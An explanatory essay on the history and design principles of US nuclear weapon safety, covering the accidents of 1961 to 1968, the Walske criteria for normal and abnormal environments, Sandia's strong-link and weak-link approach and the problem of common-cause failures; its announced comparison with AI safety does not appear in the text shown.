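# Normal and Abnormal Environments in Nuclear Weapons Safety, and Their Use as a Model for AI Safety

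## Nuclear weapon accidents and the failure of early safety claims

Engineers of United States nuclear weapons divide the conditions a weapon may meet into two kinds. Normal environments are the storage, handling and operating conditions they expect. Abnormal environments are unexpected, such as a fire, a plane crash or a lightning strike. A weapon has to stay safe in both, but engineers expect it to work only in a normal environment, where it must remain fully reliable. Since 1968 the Department of Defense has set a separate limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in each kind of environment. A more recent question is whether developers of artificial intelligence could divide their safety requirements in the same way.

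The distinction between normal and abnormal environments came out of a decade of accidents and a growing suspicion among a few engineers that the safety figures then in use meant very little.

### The weapon and its two kinds of explosion

Three laboratories design American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are responsible for the nuclear parts. Sandia National Laboratories is responsible for most of the rest, including the electrical system that arms and fires the weapon. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), Sandia also integrates the parts into a complete system, which makes it responsible for the safety of the whole weapon.

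Sandia's engineers must meet a requirement known as always/never: the weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. The two goals conflict, because a switch that blocks an accidental firing signal is one more part that can fail and leave a dud in wartime. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army raised this objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to give missile warheads an extra switch that would close only when it sensed the forces of flight.

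Reliability had come first. William Stevens, who became the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department in 1968, describes the early priorities in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), his history of the laboratory's work on safety, security and use control ("S2C"). He reports that in the 1940s the country had nuclear material for only a few bombs, and designers aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses. They duplicated components to meet this target because some were ordinary goods, such as clock timers from household ovens.

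Most of these weapons work by implosion. A shell of high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or enriched uranium, called the pit. Electrical detonators set off the explosive at several points at the same instant, and the blast squeezes the pit evenly enough to start a runaway chain reaction. In a crash or a fire the explosive may also go off, but it will almost certainly start at a single point. The squeeze is then lopsided, and a well-designed weapon produces next to no nuclear yield. (Designers draw the line at the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.)

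If an accident sets off a weapon's conventional explosives, the blast can turn its plutonium into a fine oxide dust that spreads downwind and can cause cancer in people who inhale it. A nuclear detonation could destroy a city. Sandia worried most that stray electricity in the wiring might reach the detonators and fire them together, causing such a detonation. None of the 32 accidents on the official American list caused even a partial nuclear detonation, but several scattered radioactive material.

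### Removable capsules and sealed weapons

The early bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion in storage because their nuclear material was in a capsule kept in a separate container. The crew inserted the capsule after take-off, which took about half an hour on the Mark 4 bomb that entered the stockpile in 1949. Stevens describes this separation as an "absolute, not probabilistic" control. Accidents were already common, with Weaver counting more than 30 accidents and lesser incidents between 1951 and 1960, but a bomb without its capsule could do no more than a large conventional bomb.

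Some later designs used a motor-driven screw to move the capsule into place. This saved time but made the weapon less safe, because an accident could start the motor or force the parts together (Donnell, 2011, slides for *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*).

In the second half of the 1950s, the laboratories switched to sealed weapons, in which the pit sits inside the explosive from the day of manufacture. Sealed weapons needed less nuclear material and maintenance, exposed workers to less radiation, and were ready for immediate use. Missiles practically required them, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight.

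Sealing the plutonium inside the weapon removed the one safeguard that had not depended on probability. Any accidental detonation of the explosive could now scatter plutonium, and only switches and other electrical parts kept stray power from the detonators. Meanwhile, the Air Force kept B-52 bombers carrying these weapons in the air around the clock so that an attack on their bases could not destroy every bomber.

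### Four accidents, 1961 to 1968

The main barrier inside a bomb was its ready/safe switch, which interrupted the firing circuit when set to safe. A small motor turned the switch to ready when the crew sent a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. Other switches sensed acceleration or air pressure and closed when the bomb was falling.

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two bombs on board. One bomb fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other landed by parachute with little damage, after going through much of what it would have in a deliberate drop. The break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, the ready/safe switch, was still set to safe. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage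 switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Another Sandia report concluded that one of the bombs was virtually "armed" when it crashed, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

A loose wire or a short circuit in the aircraft could supply the voltage that turned that switch, and a bored crewman playing with the control could also turn it. In 1962, ground staff at an overseas base unloaded four bombs and found all four switches in the armed position. Stevens describes how one of his engineers, Paul Souder, investigated for seven months and found that a loose nut in a junction box had connected an arming line to an obsolete radar-heating circuit. Because the Department of Defense did not class the event as an accident, it had no duty to send a response team, and Stevens backed Souder's inquiry under another part of his job.

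The case was not isolated. Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that were operated by malfunction or human error between 1961 and 1981. This count does not give a failure rate without the number of switches in service, but it does show that the last barrier at Goldsboro could not be trusted to hold. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* records that when Sandia reviewed older weapons in the 1970s, it gave priority to those carried by aircraft, partly because switch incidents were so frequent.

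The accident at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, on December 8, 1964, exposed a different weakness in weapon design. According to Wolfgang, the designers had not foreseen the combination of conditions the weapons met there, extreme cold followed by intense heat. A B-58 bomber was taxiing over ice when the jet blast of the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. Its landing gear hit a concrete manhole box and the aircraft caught fire. Parts of five nuclear weapons burned, according to the Defense Department's summary, though Stevens gives the number on board as four. The contamination stayed close to the wreck. Proving a weapon against cold and, separately, against fire does not show how it will behave when exposed to both. Designers seem to have learned this only later. Stevens, who was at Sandia at the time, could recall no particular concern among its weapon developers about how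 their hardware behaved in accidents.

Accidents at Palomares and Thule made the danger public. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven of the eleven men in the two aircraft. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated on impact and spread plutonium. A third bomb landed without exploding, and the fourth sank in the sea, where searchers recovered it in April. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On January 21, 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated, and crews spent four months removing about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris.

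Contamination from earlier accidents had stayed on military property, but these two crashes contaminated the territory of two allies, whose representatives watched the clean-up. The Air Force ended the airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. Neither crash produced a nuclear yield, which an optimist could see as a success for the electrical safeguards. A pessimist could see it as luck, because the safeguards had now survived several violent accidents that nobody had designed them to withstand.

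### The one-in-a-million assurance

Officials had been telling the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". The figures behind such statements varied widely. Weaver describes an early Defense Department study which assumed that Americans would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It set the limit at 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Another study put the chance at 1 in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon that stayed in storage. For weapons loaded on aircraft, it estimated a 1 in 5 chance that a hydrogen bomb would explode by accident in any given decade, and it considered an accidental atomic bomb explosion certain over the same period.

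By the 1960s the usual requirement for a new weapon was one in a million. A typical version limited to that figure the probability of a premature nuclear detonation "from random component failure" during storage, transport, handling and maintenance. Stevens objects that the number was "dimensionless". It might have applied to each weapon, to each type of weapon, or to the whole stockpile for a year. The choice matters a great deal. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, then the national risk was

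10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

Stevens credits this reading to Carl Walske, the Defense Department official who led the talks on the requirement in 1967 and 1968, and adds that no one in authority could have accepted a risk of 1 in 100. Sandia's designers had instead meant one in a million for each accident involving one weapon. On that reading, thirty such accidents would carry a combined risk of about 3 in 100,000. The two readings of the same phrase therefore implied national risks that differed by a factor of more than three hundred. The talks led to the Walske criteria of 1968, which set separate limits, in different units, for normal and abnormal environments.

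Expressing the risk as a probability did not provide evidence of how small it was, and the accident record could not come close to confirming one in a million. Thirty-two accidents occurred without a nuclear detonation, but such a run would occur more than half the time even if each accident carried a 1 in 50 chance of one. Many of the 32 also involved capsule weapons, which could hardly have produced a nuclear detonation anyway.

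Calculation was not much better. Stevens recalls military contractors who presented probabilities such as 10⁻¹¹ for sequences of failures on which no statistics existed. He also distrusted multiplying small probabilities together. For one weapon, analysts put the chance of a nuclear yield at about 1 in 1,000 if the explosive went off at a particular spot. They could still reach one in a million by assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would go off there, but any errors in the two guesses would multiply too. Sandia also ran a computer program on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, which it chose because the switching resembled that of an early weapon and was not secret. Even the stove had too many possible paths to failure for anyone to work through.

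### Tests on damaged components

Stevens wanted arguments that a sceptic could check by looking at the hardware. His new department included a group led by Stan Spray, an engineer who had worked for him earlier in the decade. From 1969, Spray's group and Sandia's materials specialists burned, baked and crushed weapon components to see how they responded.

Designers had been counting on accident damage to help keep weapons safe. In the paper that accompanies his slides, Donnell gives two of their working assumptions: that soldered joints would come open in an accident, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Nobody had any technical basis for relying on these assumptions, though both are plausible. Heat melts solder, for example, and a melted joint breaks the circuit, which then cannot fire a detonator.

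For the first two years the work concentrated on bare materials, such as the plastic coatings of copper wires, then moved on to printed circuit boards embedded in protective plastic. Intact plastic insulates, but when the researchers heated it without oxygen, it decomposed irreversibly and its electrical resistance collapsed. The charred material then carried current between circuits that the designer had kept apart. Stevens reports that, within a certain range of temperatures and heating times, short circuits were "to be expected" in every combination of board and plastic they tested. The solder in a heat-sensitive fuse, which was supposed to melt and cut the current, could flow back into place and reconnect the wires. Weaver adds that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and that an impact could force a switch closed.

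One test contradicted the belief that a short to ground was harmless. The group sent a very high current through the ground circuit of a board, and the charring and splattered metal created new conducting paths between other circuits. The board came from the W72, a newly developed warhead for the Walleye glide bomb. About five of the warheads had left the production line. Sandia's managers immediately urged the government to stop production and recall them, and engineers added fuses to keep such currents out.

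Spray's group kept its charred specimens in what colleagues called the "burned board room" and showed them to Sandia's managers and Defense Department visitors. The specimens showed that a circuit diagram describes only an undamaged weapon. A fire may create connections that are not in the diagram, including some that lead from a power source to the detonators. The specimens did not prove that any particular weapon would have detonated in a fire, but Sandia concluded that it could count a part as a safeguard in an accident only if the part had been designed to behave predictably in one. This became the starting point of Sandia's later design approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS).

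## The two environments and the requirement set for each

Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Defense Department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for building nuclear weapons. On March 14, 1968, less than eight weeks after the Thule crash, Walske sent the commission a letter limiting the probability that component malfunctions would cause a premature nuclear detonation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces the two limits:

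- In normal environments, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per exposure or accident.

Both limits apply only until the weapon receives its prearm signal, because a weapon on its way to a target is supposed to detonate. The firing system must receive this signal before the last steps of arming and firing can take place. According to Wolfgang, the signal in Walske's letter was the acceleration of launch, and a warhead that had not undergone it could not arm.

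*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) gives a looser limit for the next stage: 1 in 1,000 for bombs and 1 in 10,000 for missile warheads. This limit applies until the weapon arms its firing set, the unit that powers the detonators. Arming should happen as close to the target as designers can reliably manage. In 2011, Donnell wondered whether Sandia had thought enough about safety after launch, and whether hitting the right target should count as part of it.

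Walske's letter did not specify how large a nuclear reaction had to be to count as a detonation. A second memo, in April 1968, required that if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design must meet this limit without relying on a safety device. Later versions of the two main limits use the same four-pound threshold.

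### Where the line falls

Walske's letter defines normal environments as the expected conditions that a weapon must survive "without degradation in operational reliability". Abnormal environments are those in which nobody expects the weapon to remain fully reliable. For details, the letter refers to two documents for each type of weapon. The military characteristics state how the weapon must perform, and the stockpile-to-target sequence describes what it may go through between storage and use, including transport, maintenance, attachment to a missile and standing on alert.

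Whether an environment is normal or abnormal therefore depends on whether the weapon must still work, however harsh the conditions are. Sandia's working paper *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) treats an arrested landing, in which a cable drags an aircraft to a stop, as a normal environment and a low-speed crash as an abnormal one. The crash may be no more violent than the landing, but crews make arrested landings on purpose and need the bomb to work afterwards. Similarly, a nuclear artillery shell has to work after a cannon has fired it and set it spinning, so those conditions are normal for the shell.

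Reclassifying a condition changes both halves of the requirement. If the military moves a condition from abnormal to normal, designers have to make the weapon work after exposure to it and fit its risk into the one-in-a-billion allowance for the weapon's whole life.

Wolfgang lists extreme heat, cold or humidity in storage among the possible abnormal environments. Suppose the stockpile-to-target sequence gives a temperature range for a bunker, and the cooling fails on a hot day. Once the bunker is hotter than that range, the weapon is in an abnormal environment, even though there has been no crash or fire. The weapon must stay safe, but the military has no guarantee that it will work later.

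Combined stresses, like the cold and fire at Bunker Hill, are harder to classify. By 1972 the guidance for new weapons listed fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and fragments. These six conditions make fifteen possible pairs, which can also vary in order and severity. The 1972 working paper says that precise definitions of accident conditions are difficult to write and recommends designs that depend less on them.

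Other accidents are left off the list because someone judges them too improbable. A diagram in Donnell's slides shows conditions ranging from routine to "incredible", and the specified conditions cover only part of that range. Current rules apply the one-in-a-million limit only to "credible" accidents, so whether the limit covers an accident depends on whether someone judges it credible. Donnell proposes designing a weapon that stays safe even in accidents nobody has thought of. He still ends by asking whether unforeseen events on the scale of the Fukushima nuclear disaster could lie ahead.

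Designers cannot assume that a weapon that is safe in the worst accident will also be safe in milder ones. Donnell notes that "the very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous". He does not explain why, but the tests on burned circuit boards suggest a reason. A very intense fire can destroy the parts that fire the detonators, which leaves the weapon harmless as a nuclear device. A more moderate fire may leave the power source and detonators working but create stray connections between circuits. The same can be true of mechanical accidents. According to the 1972 working paper, a tumbling weapon may give the same accelerometer reading as a launch. A harder blow might have broken the accelerometer.

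### Why the limit for accidents is larger

One in a million is a thousand times larger than one in a billion, so the Defense Department may seem to have accepted more risk in a fire than in a bunker. But the normal limit covers a weapon's entire life, while the abnormal limit applies only if an accident happens. To compare them, one has to multiply the abnormal limit by the chance of an accident. Suppose that 1 weapon in 1,000 has an accident at some point in its life. This rate is only an illustration, and the real one has varied greatly over time. The lifetime risk of a nuclear detonation in an accident is then at most

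1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

the same as the limit for normal environments. If 1 weapon in 100 had an accident, the result would be ten times higher, even though every weapon met its requirement.

The criteria do not limit the accident rate, which depends largely on how the armed services move and deploy their weapons. The services can reduce the total risk without altering the weapons, as the Air Force did when it ended the airborne alert. They could raise it again by flying armed bombers more often.

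Stating the units removed most of the ambiguity that had troubled Stevens. For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, the normal limit allows a combined risk of 1 in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetimes, compared with 1 in 100 under Walske's reading of the old requirement. The phrase "per warhead exposure or accident" is still somewhat vague. If the abnormal limit applies to each bomb separately, a crash like the one at Thule, where four bombs burned, could carry a risk of 4 in a million and still comply.

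No test programme could confirm either number. Brewer calculates that engineers would need about 700 tests without a failure to have 50 percent confidence in a figure of 1 in 1,000, and then only for one set of conditions. By the same arithmetic, 1 in a million would take about 700,000 tests. Sandia instead "asserts" that a weapon meets the limits, based on its design, basic physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The panel that reported to the House Armed Services Committee in 1990 also considered it physically impossible to confirm such figures for every contingency. It saw "nothing magic" in the numbers and cared more about having good grounds to believe that a weapon met them.

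### Deliberate attack

The Walske criteria deal with malfunctions and accidents. Sandia puts deliberate attack by an intelligent adversary in a third category, malevolent environments. The separation makes sense because a saboteur who has studied the design will look for the weapon's weakest point, and can deliberately cause a sequence of events that would almost never occur by chance. Probabilities estimated for accidents therefore can't be used to judge the danger of an attack.

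Current rules separate safety from use control by intent. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) assigns mistakes to safety and malicious acts to use control. Use control means allowing authorised use of a weapon while blocking or delaying any other use. If a technician connects the wrong cable, the act falls under safety if it was an accident and under use control if it was meant to set off the weapon.

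New and refurbished weapons "must" have features that prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident, but only "should" have features that prevent deliberate unauthorised use. To prevent such use, the Department of Energy also relies on guards and personnel screening. It specifies the built-in features partly by how long they would delay an intruder, and keeps the required times secret. A separate order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), covers deliberate unauthorised use in more detail.

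### Plutonium and the older weapons

The criteria also did not cover plutonium dispersal. A weapon could scatter its plutonium over a town and still meet both limits, so neither the Palomares nor the Thule accident would have counted as a failure.

In 1990 there was no numerical standard for plutonium dispersal. The House Armed Services Committee's panel estimated that an explosion of one weapon's conventional explosive could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, and that the cleanup would cost more than half a billion dollars. A fire without an explosion would contaminate only about one square kilometre, since it produces coarser particles that people are less likely to inhale. A useful standard would therefore have to specify how the plutonium escapes as well as how much. The Energy Department's 2026 order still gives no number. It requires only that designers include features to reduce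 dispersal in credible abnormal environments.

The second gap concerned existing weapons. According to Wolfgang, the criteria applied to new weapons and those being refurbished. By 1972 Sandia had worked out how to meet the criteria with ENDS, and the first bomb to use it entered the stockpile in 1977, but thousands of older weapons stayed in service without it.

Stevens recalled that when his colleagues proposed a refit in 1974, Sandia's managers reacted with anything from indifference to direct opposition. Some argued that a refit would imply the laboratory had made mistakes, and that new weapons would soon replace the old ones anyway. The government's budget had similar priorities. The 1990 panel found that the improvement programme had favoured the production of new weapons, and that many old ones had remained in the stockpile while the services waited for replacements. In 1985, a presidential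 task group had already called it "distressing" that modifications began only in 1984, although the technical means had been known since 1973.

At the beginning of 1990, ENDS protected about 52 percent of the stockpile. The rest did not meet the criteria in Walske's 1968 letter. The panel singled out the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on ground alert. People had raised concerns about it repeatedly since 1974. A fire might break out when crews started the engines for a drill, or another aircraft might crash into a loaded bomber. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the concerns had become public.

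### How much more safety to buy

The physicist Sidney Drell chaired the 1990 panel, and its report is usually known by his name. The panel saw no technical reason to delay the changes it recommended. It wanted ENDS in every weapon. For all weapons carried by aircraft, it also wanted insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off, and fire-resistant pits, which can contain molten plutonium for several hours in a jet fuel fire.

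The panel based part of its case on recent three-dimensional computer models, which had shown that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than designers had believed. It also argued that those responsible for a weapon should have to prove it safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It admitted that the question "How safe is safe enough?" had no clear answer, but thought the possible harm to the public and to national security justified every reasonable effort.

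Five years later, a critic of the weapons laboratories at the Los Alamos Study Group made the opposite case. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, argued that further redesign would cost far too much for the risk it removed. His example, which came from the physicists Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel, was an explosion of ten submarine missile warheads at a base upwind of Seattle. They estimated about 1,000 eventual cancer deaths and assumed, for the sake of argument, a 0.1 percent chance of such an accident each year. That gives

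1,000 deaths × 0.001 per year = 1 expected death per year.

Fitting some 3,000 warheads with insensitive explosive would cost about $1 billion, or roughly $100 million for each death avoided. The figure per death holds if the benefit lasts about ten years. Highway improvements cost between $30,000 and $300,000 for each life saved. Mello added that the Navy had since begun to load missiles and warheads separately, which made the accident less likely and the refit even less cost-effective.

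The comparison holds even if the accident is a hundred times more likely than assumed, because the refit would still cost about $1 million per death avoided. But the calculation leaves out the clean-up, the diplomatic damage and the possible effects on national security, which weighed heavily with the panel. It also covers only plutonium dispersal, so it does not justify leaving a weapon exposed to accidental nuclear detonation. Mello regarded ENDS as the solution to that problem and welcomed the retirement of the last weapons without it. The panel had called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive.

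The dispute was therefore about the explosives and pits, and Drell's position on these had changed by 1995. He and Bob Peurifoy, who had championed the refits at Sandia, now opposed changing the nuclear components. New designs would need nuclear tests, and the two men thought that ending testing would do more for nuclear safety by discouraging other countries from building weapons. Mello preferred to make accidents rarer. President George H. W. Bush had taken the bombers off alert in 1991, which left fewer weapons on aircraft that could crash or catch fire. A lower accident rate reduces the risk of both plutonium dispersal and nuclear detonation.

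### The wording now in force

The Department of Energy approved its current order on August 5, 2026, and the order keeps both of Walske's numbers. The abnormal limit now applies to each "credible" accident or exposure to an abnormal environment. Instead of the prearm signal, the order refers to "enabling input stimuli", the special signals or flight conditions that operate a weapon's safety devices. Project officers from the two departments approve these stimuli for each weapon. The order presents the limits as the Energy Department's position when it negotiates the military characteristics of a new or refurbished weapon, so they do not automatically bind older weapons.

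The order also defines each environment in two ways. For weapons in military hands, it keeps the 1968 test of whether the weapon must remain reliable. For the Energy Department's own work, such as assembly and dismantlement, an abnormal environment is one that nobody expects during the operation. The difference makes sense because a half-assembled weapon does not have to be reliable.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) contains no numerical limits. It requires measures to prevent inadvertent arming, launch or release "in all normal and credible abnormal environments", and defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility, without absolute assurance. It also forbids personnel from deliberately exposing weapons to abnormal physical environments, except in an emergency. Its definitions of the two environments closely follow Walske's, but the stockpile-to-target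 sequence must now describe digital environments as well as physical ones.

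## How one weapon design is made safe in both environments

Sandia meets both of Walske's limits with a single safety system, ENDS. The system has to keep stray energy away from the detonators in a storage bunker and in a burning aircraft, but let the firing signals through when a crew uses the weapon as intended. It is based on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

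Isolation means keeping the parts needed for detonation behind barriers that stray energy cannot cross. Weaver describes these barriers as complete Faraday cages, which are conducting shells that block outside electric fields. A weapon in a completely closed shell would be safe but could never fire, so designers leave an opening and guard it with a strong link, a switch built to keep blocking energy in severe accidents.

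Incompatibility means making the enabling signal unlike anything nature or an accident would produce. The old ready/safe switch did not meet this requirement, and switches that sensed acceleration or air pressure were not much better. As Donnell notes, a falling bomb meets essentially the same conditions whether a crew dropped it on purpose or an accident released it.

Sandia's solution was the unique signal, a complex pattern that shows human intent. A strong link lets arming signals through only after it receives the correct pattern. According to Weaver, the weapon does not store the pattern before the crew deliberately arms it. If the link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in its safe position, so a garbled signal makes the weapon a dud.

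Designers also have to avoid using common forms of power as enabling signals. Wolfgang gives the example of 440-volt three-phase current, which is a standard commercial supply.

Inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. Burning jet fuel or rocket propellant can weaken even exotic alloys, and the strong links will eventually fail too. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that is essential to detonation and built to fail early in an accident. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel sprinkler head does.

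Sandia prefers safeguards that do not have to be switched on in time. Brewer contrasts an air bag, which protects a driver only if something triggers it, with a physical barrier, which is already in place. A strong link starts in its safe position and stays there. A weak link does have to change, but the heat of the accident changes it, so no sensor or battery has to work.

### One warhead in three situations

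Wolfgang shows how the principles combine in a hypothetical warhead, which does not represent any real American design. Signals from the missile have to pass through three switches: an ordinary internal safety switch and two strong links, which Wolfgang draws as a combination lock and a padlock. Behind them is the weak link, drawn as an ice cream bar, which must be intact for the warhead to fire.

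In a normal environment, all three switches are in working order. Each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting energy through when it should not. If the switches fail independently, the chance that all three do so is at most

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

which is the limit for normal environments. The weak link contributes nothing to this figure, because it blocks nothing while it is intact. Its job in a normal environment is to work, since otherwise the weapon would be a dud.

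Now suppose that a road accident brings a live power line down on the warhead. Wolfgang assumes that the crash has damaged and bypassed the internal switch. The two strong links still hold, and they give

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is the limit for abnormal environments. Nothing has heated the weak link, so it offers no protection, and the strong links have to meet the limit by themselves. Donnell reports that Sandia requires at least three safety subsystems in each weapon, usually one for normal environments and two for abnormal ones. The thousandfold difference between the two limits matches the loss of one subsystem in the accident.

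In the last case, the vehicle's fuel also catches fire while the power line is still live. The strong links hold at first, but as they heat up, engineers can no longer count on a 1 in 1,000 figure for either one. Wolfgang calls their safety level at this stage "unknown but lesser", so engineers cannot multiply the two figures to show that the weapon meets its limit.

The weak link must therefore fail while the strong links are still reliable. Once it has failed, the weapon cannot detonate even if full power reaches the firing circuits. Wolfgang describes the links as being in a "thermal race" and asks whether a steel lock or an ice cream bar will melt faster. The danger is a period when the strong links have failed but the weak link still works.

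The weak link must also fail permanently. In Spray's tests, melted solder in a fuse sometimes flowed back and reconnected the circuit. If a weak link recovered this way as a fire cooled, the weapon would work again, but its ruined strong links would no longer protect it.

All three cases concern electrical energy that could reach the detonators. A fire or impact can also set off the high explosive directly, as happened at Palomares and Thule. Brewer calls this a "back door" scenario, in which the detonation system plays at most a secondary role. The links cannot prevent it, so safety then depends on the weapon's nuclear design, which has to meet the separate limit for an explosion that starts at a single point.

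### Why the safeguards must fail independently

Sandia could in principle use one excellent switch instead of two good ones, but it could never test such a switch adequately. Suppose a switch fails with probability *p* each time engineers test it. The chance that *n* tests all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 700 tests that Brewer calculated for a 1 in 1,000 claim give only 50 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, engineers need about 3/*p* tests without a failure, enough that a part with failure rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests, and a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 needs about 3 million. Wolfgang points out that tests on this scale would use up far more parts than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons.

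Two switches at 1 in 1,000 would need about 6,000 tests between them, a saving of a factor of 500. But the saving depends on an assumption that these tests do not check. Engineers can multiply the two figures only if the failure of one switch leaves the other no more likely to fail. In general,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose one accident in 100,000 defeats both strong links together, and that they otherwise fail independently at the permitted rate. The pair then fails in about

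1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 11/1,000,000

of accidents, or 11 times as often as the limit allows. Testing would probably miss the problem. Even if engineers exposed the complete pair to 3,000 realistic accidents, they would have only about a 3 percent chance of seeing the shared failure once. Better switches would hardly help either. If each link became ten times more reliable on its own, the pair would still fail ten times too often, because the shared cause would remain.

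Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) distinguishes it from the narrower common-mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same way. A maintenance worker who follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open causes a common-mode failure. A lightning strike may short-circuit one part, melt another and push a third into an unsafe position, so the parts fail in different ways from the same cause. Using two different kinds of switch may prevent a common-mode failure but still leave both switches exposed to lightning.

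Designers try to make the links differ in function and timing, and to separate them physically. The links can differ in their materials, their mechanisms and the type of energy that operates them. They can also require separate events at separate moments, and distance or barriers can keep them apart. Brewer suggests checking whether a change to the signal that enables the weapon would force engineers to modify both safety features. If it would, the features may share something that could defeat them together.

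None of this measures independence. Brewer observes that the textbook definition relies on plentiful data, which nobody has for nuclear weapon accidents, and quotes a statistics textbook that calls any other basis for declaring events independent "necessarily subjective". In an earlier presentation, *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (2009), Brewer warns that multiplying the figures "requires great confidence in the degree of independence achieved". People tend to be overconfident, partly because extra safeguards can encourage riskier behaviour, as when drivers of safer cars become reckless.

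### The argument from physical principles

No laboratory could test every combination of accident conditions. In *A thematic approach to system safety* (1997), Ekman and colleagues at Sandia argue that designers can instead choose a few safety features whose behaviour follows from basic physics, and combine them into a "safety theme", a short statement of what keeps the system safe. They say designers then need neither a complete list of accidents nor an upper limit on how severe an accident could be.

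The thermal weak link shows why this is plausible. Suppose it melts at a much lower temperature than the strong links can withstand. If the parts heat up together, any fire hot enough to destroy the strong links will destroy the weak link first. A hotter fire destroys them sooner, but in the same order. The designer therefore doesn't need to know whether the fuel will come from a truck or a bomber, or how hot the fire will get.

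Wolfgang draws the same lesson from the accident at Bunker Hill. A weapon designed for a list of accidents has been shown to be safe only in those accidents, while one designed to a theme may stay safe in an accident nobody imagined.

Ekman and colleagues apply the method to a catalytic reactor, a vessel in which a catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction. Suppose, for illustration, that the main danger is a runaway reaction that bursts the vessel. A conventional design might rely on temperature sensors, alarms and automatic valves, and its analysts would have to work out how each could fail. A designer following Sandia's method would look for a physical property that stops the reaction. For example, the reaction might depend on a catalyst that heat permanently destroys well before the vessel weakens, so that the catalyst would act as a weak link.

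The operator could keep the alarms and automatic valves, since they may prevent many minor accidents. But Ekman and colleagues give no safety credit to parts outside the theme. This rule keeps the number of safety-critical parts small, so engineers can study, manufacture and inspect them with special care. It also prevents designers from making a weak argument look stronger by adding devices of uncertain value. Sandia's designers, for example, had once relied on soldered joints coming open in a fire.

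Sandia also applied its principles to the controls of a gas furnace. *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* (1998) uses this example to contrast those principles with conventional practice. A furnace, like a weapon, has to release a large amount of energy on command and hold it back at all other times. The reactor and furnace examples show that engineers can apply the principles outside weapons, but neither provides an accident record to show how well they work there.

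### The order of failure in a fire

Walske's limits are probabilities, and the weak link's lower melting point is not enough to establish how often it will fail before the strong links, because the parts may not heat up together. A fire on one side of the weapon could heat a strong link while the weak link is still cool, and a crash could damage the barriers before any fire begins. Donnell accepts that designers should assume the harsh conditions of an accident may come in the worst possible order.

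Weaver says an ENDS weapon typically has at least a thermal weak link, and that Sandia also encourages weak links that respond to impact or crushing. A thermal weak link alone does nothing in a crash without a fire, so if the crash breaches the barriers, the difference in melting points does not keep the weapon safe.

Sandia's own mathematicians treat the order of failure as uncertain. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, calculate the probability that the strong links fail before the weak links have disabled the system. For one link of each kind, their formula reduces to

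P = ∫ [1 − F_weak(t)] dF_strong(t).

Here F_weak(t) and F_strong(t) are the probabilities that the weak link and the strong link, respectively, have failed by time t. The integral multiplies the probability that the strong link fails at each moment by the probability that the weak link is still working then, and adds up the results. This multiplication again treats the two failures as independent, given the conditions of the fire.

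To check their computer programs, Helton and colleagues assign the same failure properties to every link, so every order of failure is equally likely. With one weak link and two strong links, as in Wolfgang's warhead, the weak link has a one-in-three chance of failing last and a two-in-three chance of failing after at least one strong link. A weak link therefore adds little safety unless it fails much sooner than the strong links.

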